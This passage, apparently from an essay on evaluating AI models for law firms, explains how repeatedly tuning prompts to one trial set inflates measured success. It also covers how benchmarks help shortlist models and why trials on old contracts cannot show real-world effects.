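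The firm can still tune to its own trial without noticing. Suppose it tries 27 sets of instructions on the same 100 contracts. If each set has a true success rate of 80 percent and their mistakes are unrelated, the best one will appear to succeed about 88 percent of the time. The best of Meta's 27 versions would look too good for the same reason. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that some dependence of this kind doesn't always ruin the inference, but a reliable answer may then require many more cases. It is simpler to set aside another 100 contracts and use them only once, to test the best set of instructions.

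Benchmarks remain useful for deciding which models to try. Suppose a firm can choose from 100 models, and scores on a tuned benchmark have a correlation of 0.57 with how well the models do the firm's work. If the firm takes the top scorer, it can expect a model about 1.4 standard deviations better than the average one. The best of all 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations better. If the firm instead gives the top five scorers an accurate trial and keeps the best, it can expect about 2.1, which recovers most of what it would lose by relying on the benchmark alone.

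The trial is limited because next year's contracts may differ from last year's, and even a model that gets through 300 contracts without a disaster could still cause one in every 100 contracts. Testing on old contracts also can't show whether lawyers will notice the model's mistakes or lose time checking its work. To find that out, the firm would have to let its lawyers use the model on some new contracts, chosen at random, as METR did with software developers. That would take longer and cost more than the first trial, but it would still cost much less than a year of law school for every applicant.
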